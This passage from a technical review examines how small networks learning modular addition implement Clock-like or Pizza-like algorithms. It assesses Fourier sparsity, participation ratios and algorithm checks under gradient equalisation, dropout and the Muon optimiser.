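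Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that attention directly affects the neurons. In the learned-attention networks, some first-layer neurons receive a second-order wave along with their first-order waves, and these neurons cause a patchy spread in activity away from the diagonal that the other architectures lack. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. This nonlinearity is the multiplication that Zhong and colleagues said attention makes possible, but it contributes only a little in these networks.

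Later papers differ in how they treat the distinction. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues as showing that several algorithms exist and credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying them. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* takes the map from torus to circle as the known algorithm for modular addition. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues still treat Pizza as a separate algorithm. They rule it out in their own networks, whose joined inputs would favour free phases anyway.

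### Phase alignment as a second measure

If tied and free phases are the main difference between Pizza-like and Clock-like networks, one can measure it with the same Fourier transform that gives the sparsity measures. Let û and v̂ be the complex Fourier coefficients, at a neuron's main frequency, of its responses to a and to b. Across a layer,

ρ = (sum over neurons of Re(û v̂*)) / (sum over neurons of ½(|û|² + |v̂|²)),

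where v̂* is the complex conjugate of v̂ and Re takes the real part. If the two amplitudes are equal in each neuron, ρ is the average of cos(φ1 − φ2), weighted by the neurons' power.

Sparsity measures use only |û|² and |v̂|², so they can't detect a change in ρ. The distribution of ρ across many networks could show whether the networks form two groups or a continuous range.

For transformers, ρ would still need to be paired with a second measure, the second-order share of the neurons' input variance. ρ describes only the first-order waves, so it can't detect the wave in a + b that an ideal attention-based Clock would send to its neurons, but the second-order share would. MLP-Add has ρ = 1 and no second-order share, MLP-Concat has ρ near 0 and no second-order share, and an ideal attention-based Clock would have a second-order share of 100%. The learned-attention networks of Moisescu-Pareja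 and colleagues, with ρ near 1 and a second-order share of about 1%, are much closer to MLP-Add than to either form of Clock.

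## Experiments that change sparsity while the algorithm stays the same

The Clock and Pizza experiments changed a network's architecture and looked for a change of algorithm. One can also keep the architecture and data fixed, change only how the network learns, and check whether Fourier sparsity changes while the algorithm stays the same. A good order parameter for the algorithm may vary a little within a phase, as the magnetisation of iron does while the iron warms towards its transition. But if sparsity varies widely among networks that share an algorithm, its value can't identify the algorithm.

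Sager and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind. They changed the size of each neuron's gradient, measured how the computation spread over neurons and frequencies, and checked for the Pizza algorithm before and after the change.

### Equalising the gradients

The networks learned addition modulo 31 from 60% of the table. Each network concatenated the two one-hot inputs and passed them through two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. The reference networks were trained with cross-entropy loss, weight decay and Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. They fitted the training pairs by epoch 100 and reached 95% test accuracy between epochs 1,250 and 1,500.

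The intervention acts on the first hidden layer. Let g_j be the gradient for neuron j's incoming weights, |g_j| its length, and ḡ the average length across the layer. Before Adam receives the gradient, the intervention replaces it with

g_j × ((1 − β)|g_j| + βḡ) / |g_j|.

Setting β = 0 leaves the gradients unchanged, while β = 1 gives every neuron's gradient the same length and keeps its direction.

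Equalising matters even though Adam rescales gradients, because this version of Adam adds the weight decay term to the gradient before rescaling the total. A neuron with a small gradient still takes steps of normal size, but those steps mostly shrink its weights. Equalising makes its gradient larger relative to the decay. Sager and colleagues confirmed this by rescaling only each neuron's decay, which had the same effect as equalising. Rescaling the gradient and decay together had almost no effect. The result resembles the threshold in the probability-signature theory, where a neuron fades away if its growth can't outpace weight decay.

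The rescaling has to be separate for each neuron, because the networks stayed close to the reference when groups of eight or more neurons shared one factor. Among eight alternative optimisers, only Nero, which normalises each neuron's gradient separately, spread the computation as evenly as full equalisation did.

### Counting neurons instead of frequencies

Sager and colleagues measured the spread with a participation ratio over neurons. If a_j is the length of neuron j's outgoing weights and the layer has n neurons,

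PR = (a_1 + … + a_n)² / (n(a_1² + … + a_n²)).

This quantity is 1 if all the lengths are equal and 1/n if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. Multiplying it by n gives an effective number of neurons. It equals 1/(n · IPR), where the IPR is computed over neurons instead of frequencies. A high value means the computation is spread across many neurons.

They preferred the participation ratio to a Fourier measure because it needs no Fourier basis and so works unchanged on other tasks, such as combining permutations. However, it gives no information about frequencies. They trained a transformer of the same design as the one Nanda and colleagues analysed, which relied on only five frequencies. Without any intervention, the new transformer's participation ratio was 0.955, which suggests that a network can be very sparse in frequency and still use its neurons almost equally.

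Outgoing weights can also be misleading, because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Sager and colleagues therefore computed two more versions. One multiplies each outgoing length by the neuron's average activation, and the other replaces that length with the change in the correct logit when the neuron is deleted.

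| Measure | Reference | Equalised (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Effective neurons, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Nearly unused neurons | 84 | 0 |
| Participation ratio, weighted by activation | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Participation ratio, from deletions | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Test accuracy | 0.998 | 0.976 |

A neuron is nearly unused if the length of its outgoing weight vector is less than a tenth of the layer's average. Training loss, margin and overall weight size stayed within a few percent of the reference.

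When neurons were removed in order of outgoing weight, smallest first, the reference network stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of the layer was gone, compared with 20% for the equalised network. The reference network also learned subtraction faster afterwards, in 640 epochs compared with 1,540, largely by using neurons that had been nearly unused.

Equalisation even rearranged networks that had already grokked. Within 300 epochs of the switch, the participation ratio rose from 0.60 to above 0.95, while test accuracy stayed above 98%.

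In the reference runs, the participation ratio was at least 0.997 when the network first fitted its training data. It had dropped to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%, and it changed little afterwards. The equalised networks also grokked, but their ratio finished at 0.99. Generalisation therefore doesn't require the drop, although the reference runs alone might have suggested that the ratio was an order parameter for grokking.

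### Opposite changes in neurons and layers

For each first-layer neuron, Sager and colleagues added the power in the weights for both inputs and calculated the share of the total at the strongest frequency. The mean share rose from 0.667 in the reference to 0.884 after full equalisation. With 15 frequencies available, random weights would average about 0.17. A spectrum's IPR lies between the square of its largest share and the share itself, so the mean IPR must have risen from at most 0.67 to at least 0.78.

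Neuron-level sparsity therefore increased, but the working neurons may not have become purer. The mean counts the reference's 84 nearly unused neurons equally with the rest. If their spectra were random, the other 172 neurons would need an average share of about 0.91, above the equalised network's 0.884, to produce the reference's overall mean of 0.667. The whole rise could therefore come from neurons that equalisation kept in use. Weighting each neuron by its effect on the output would show whether it does.

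The researchers tested which frequencies the layer depended on. They ranked the frequencies by total power in the first-layer weights, kept only the strongest few or the same number chosen at random, and measured test accuracy without retraining.

| Frequencies kept | Reference, strongest | Reference, random | Equalised, strongest | Equalised, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
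| 6 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The equalised network needed more frequencies to reach the same accuracy. It also lost less when the top six were removed: its accuracy fell to 0.46, compared with 0.19 for the reference. The two-point difference in full accuracy is much too small to explain these gaps. The equalised network therefore relies on more frequencies than the reference does, but not equally on all of them, since its strongest six still do better than a random six.

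This is indirect evidence that layer-level sparsity fell, because it comes from accuracy rather than from the Gini coefficient or IPR of the summed spectrum. We would expect this fall if weight decay eliminates frequencies by eliminating the neurons that carry them. When every neuron is in use, the network moves towards the pattern He and colleagues found, in which single-frequency neurons together cover every frequency.

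### How good the algorithm checks are

Sager and colleagues concluded that the reference and equalised networks use the same algorithm, and that it isn't Pizza. Part of their evidence is that distance irrelevance, which is low for Pizza, was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run. With only 31 pairs for each value of a − b, random variation unrelated to a − b would give about 0.98, so the measurements contain no sign of Pizza.

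However, this check was unlikely to fail, because networks with joined inputs tend to score high on it anyway, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found. A harder test would use an architecture that can learn either algorithm, such as a transformer near the boundary attention rate.

The researchers also fitted the logits with waves in a + b − c, then added the Pizza formula to the fit. Fitting the two formulas separately would have been uninformative because each explains 81% of the other's variance. Adding the Pizza terms raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits and 0.001 for noise, so Pizza logits could make up no more than about 0.6% of the variance. Doubled frequencies could hide Pizza's extra factor from this fit, as they did in the constant-attention network of Yip and colleagues. But Zhong and colleagues measured a distance irrelevance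 of 0.17 in a Pizza network with doubled frequencies, so the fit and the distance irrelevance together make this unlikely.

It is harder to show that one description of how the networks compute the sum fits both. The waves in a + b − c explained only 57% of the logit variance in the reference network and 42% in the equalised network. A function of a + b − c would still explain about 34% of the logit variance in a network that had memorised its training pairs, 60% of the table, and gave an equally high score to a random wrong answer on every other pair. The high test accuracy of the real networks rules out this case, but 42% is weak evidence about how they compute the sum.

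When Sager and colleagues fitted the waves to the training pairs only, the resulting function classified every held-out pair correctly. This check is weaker than it looks because the function depends only on a + b − c. Its peak is at the same value of a + b − c for every pair, so it must be right on all pairs or wrong on all of them. The imaginary memorising network would also pass this check.

Other results support the conclusion better. The part of the reference's logits that the waves didn't explain correlated at only 0.235 between seeds, so most of it looks like leftovers from random starting weights, not a second algorithm. The logits correlated at 0.43 to 0.47 between learning rules and at 0.45 between reference seeds, so changing the rule altered them about as much as changing the seed did.

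In networks with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, equalisation raised the explained variance from 66% to 90%, so spreading the computation doesn't always lower the fit. Test accuracy was 0.998 in both cases. The better fit agrees with the exact solutions, where unwanted waves cancel better as the number of neurons grows, but this cancellation doesn't explain why the fit became worse at width 256.

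Deep feedback control, a learning rule that replaces the usual gradient with signals from a feedback controller, gives a clearer example at width 256. The trained network had about 235 effective neurons, and the waves explained 90% of its logit variance. It needed an average of 9.3 frequencies to recover 95% of its accuracy, compared with 6.7 for the reference. It therefore depended on more frequencies, even though its logits were close to the Clock pattern.

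Unlike these checks, the phase alignment ρ would measure the input phases directly. A value near zero both before and after equalisation would show that the first layer still combined its inputs in the Clock-like way.

### Other changes to training

Few other experiments change only the training method and include both a Fourier measure and a check of the learned algorithm. The closest is an older one in which Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step.

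| Work | Change | Fourier result | Check of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sager and colleagues | Equalised gradients | Sparser neurons, broader layer | Distance irrelevance; fits with Clock and Pizza formulas |
| Nanda and colleagues | Dropout instead of weight decay | Broader embedding | Fit with Clock formula |
| Doshi and colleagues | Added weight decay or dropout | Sparser neurons | None |
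| Wang | Muon instead of AdamW | Broader embedding | None |

With dropout, the embedding's Gini coefficient was between 0.19 and 0.26, and the networks used five to nine key frequencies. One-layer transformers trained with weight decay on the same modulus had Gini coefficients of 0.62 to 0.80 and two to five key frequencies, though they also had more training data. The Clock formula explained 86 to 89% of the logit variance when dropout switched off half the neurons, and 71 to 74% when it switched off a fifth. The formula would explain about 81% for a Pizza network, so these figures don't establish which algorithm the dropout networks used.

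Doshi and colleagues found that dropout had the opposite effect on individual neurons. In networks trained with some wrong labels, both dropout and weight decay shifted the neurons towards high IPRs and nearly eliminated the memorising ones. Sager and colleagues found that dropout also spreads the computation over more neurons, with a participation ratio of 0.99 when half of them are switched off. The three studies suggest that dropout, like equalisation, makes neurons sparser and the layer broader. But they used different architectures, and nobody has measured all three effects in one network.

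In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) changed the optimiser of a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 97. Muon replaces each weight matrix's update with one that has roughly equal strength in every direction. It trained only the matrices inside the network, while the embedding kept AdamW. Both versions grokked, but the IPR of the embedding's pooled spectrum was 0.085 with AdamW throughout and 0.022 with Muon, close to the 0.021 of a perfectly flat spectrum over 48 frequencies.

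By this measure, a network that generalises can have an embedding almost as unstructured as an untrained one. The pooled IPR, which Wang calls a coarse proxy, can't distinguish an embedding with waves at every frequency from noise. Wang argues that Muon did not leave the embedding near its starting point, because the embedding moved by about 99% of its initial length with either optimiser. But weight decay could also produce that 99% by shrinking the initial embedding almost to zero, and a shrunken random embedding would also have a flat spectrum.
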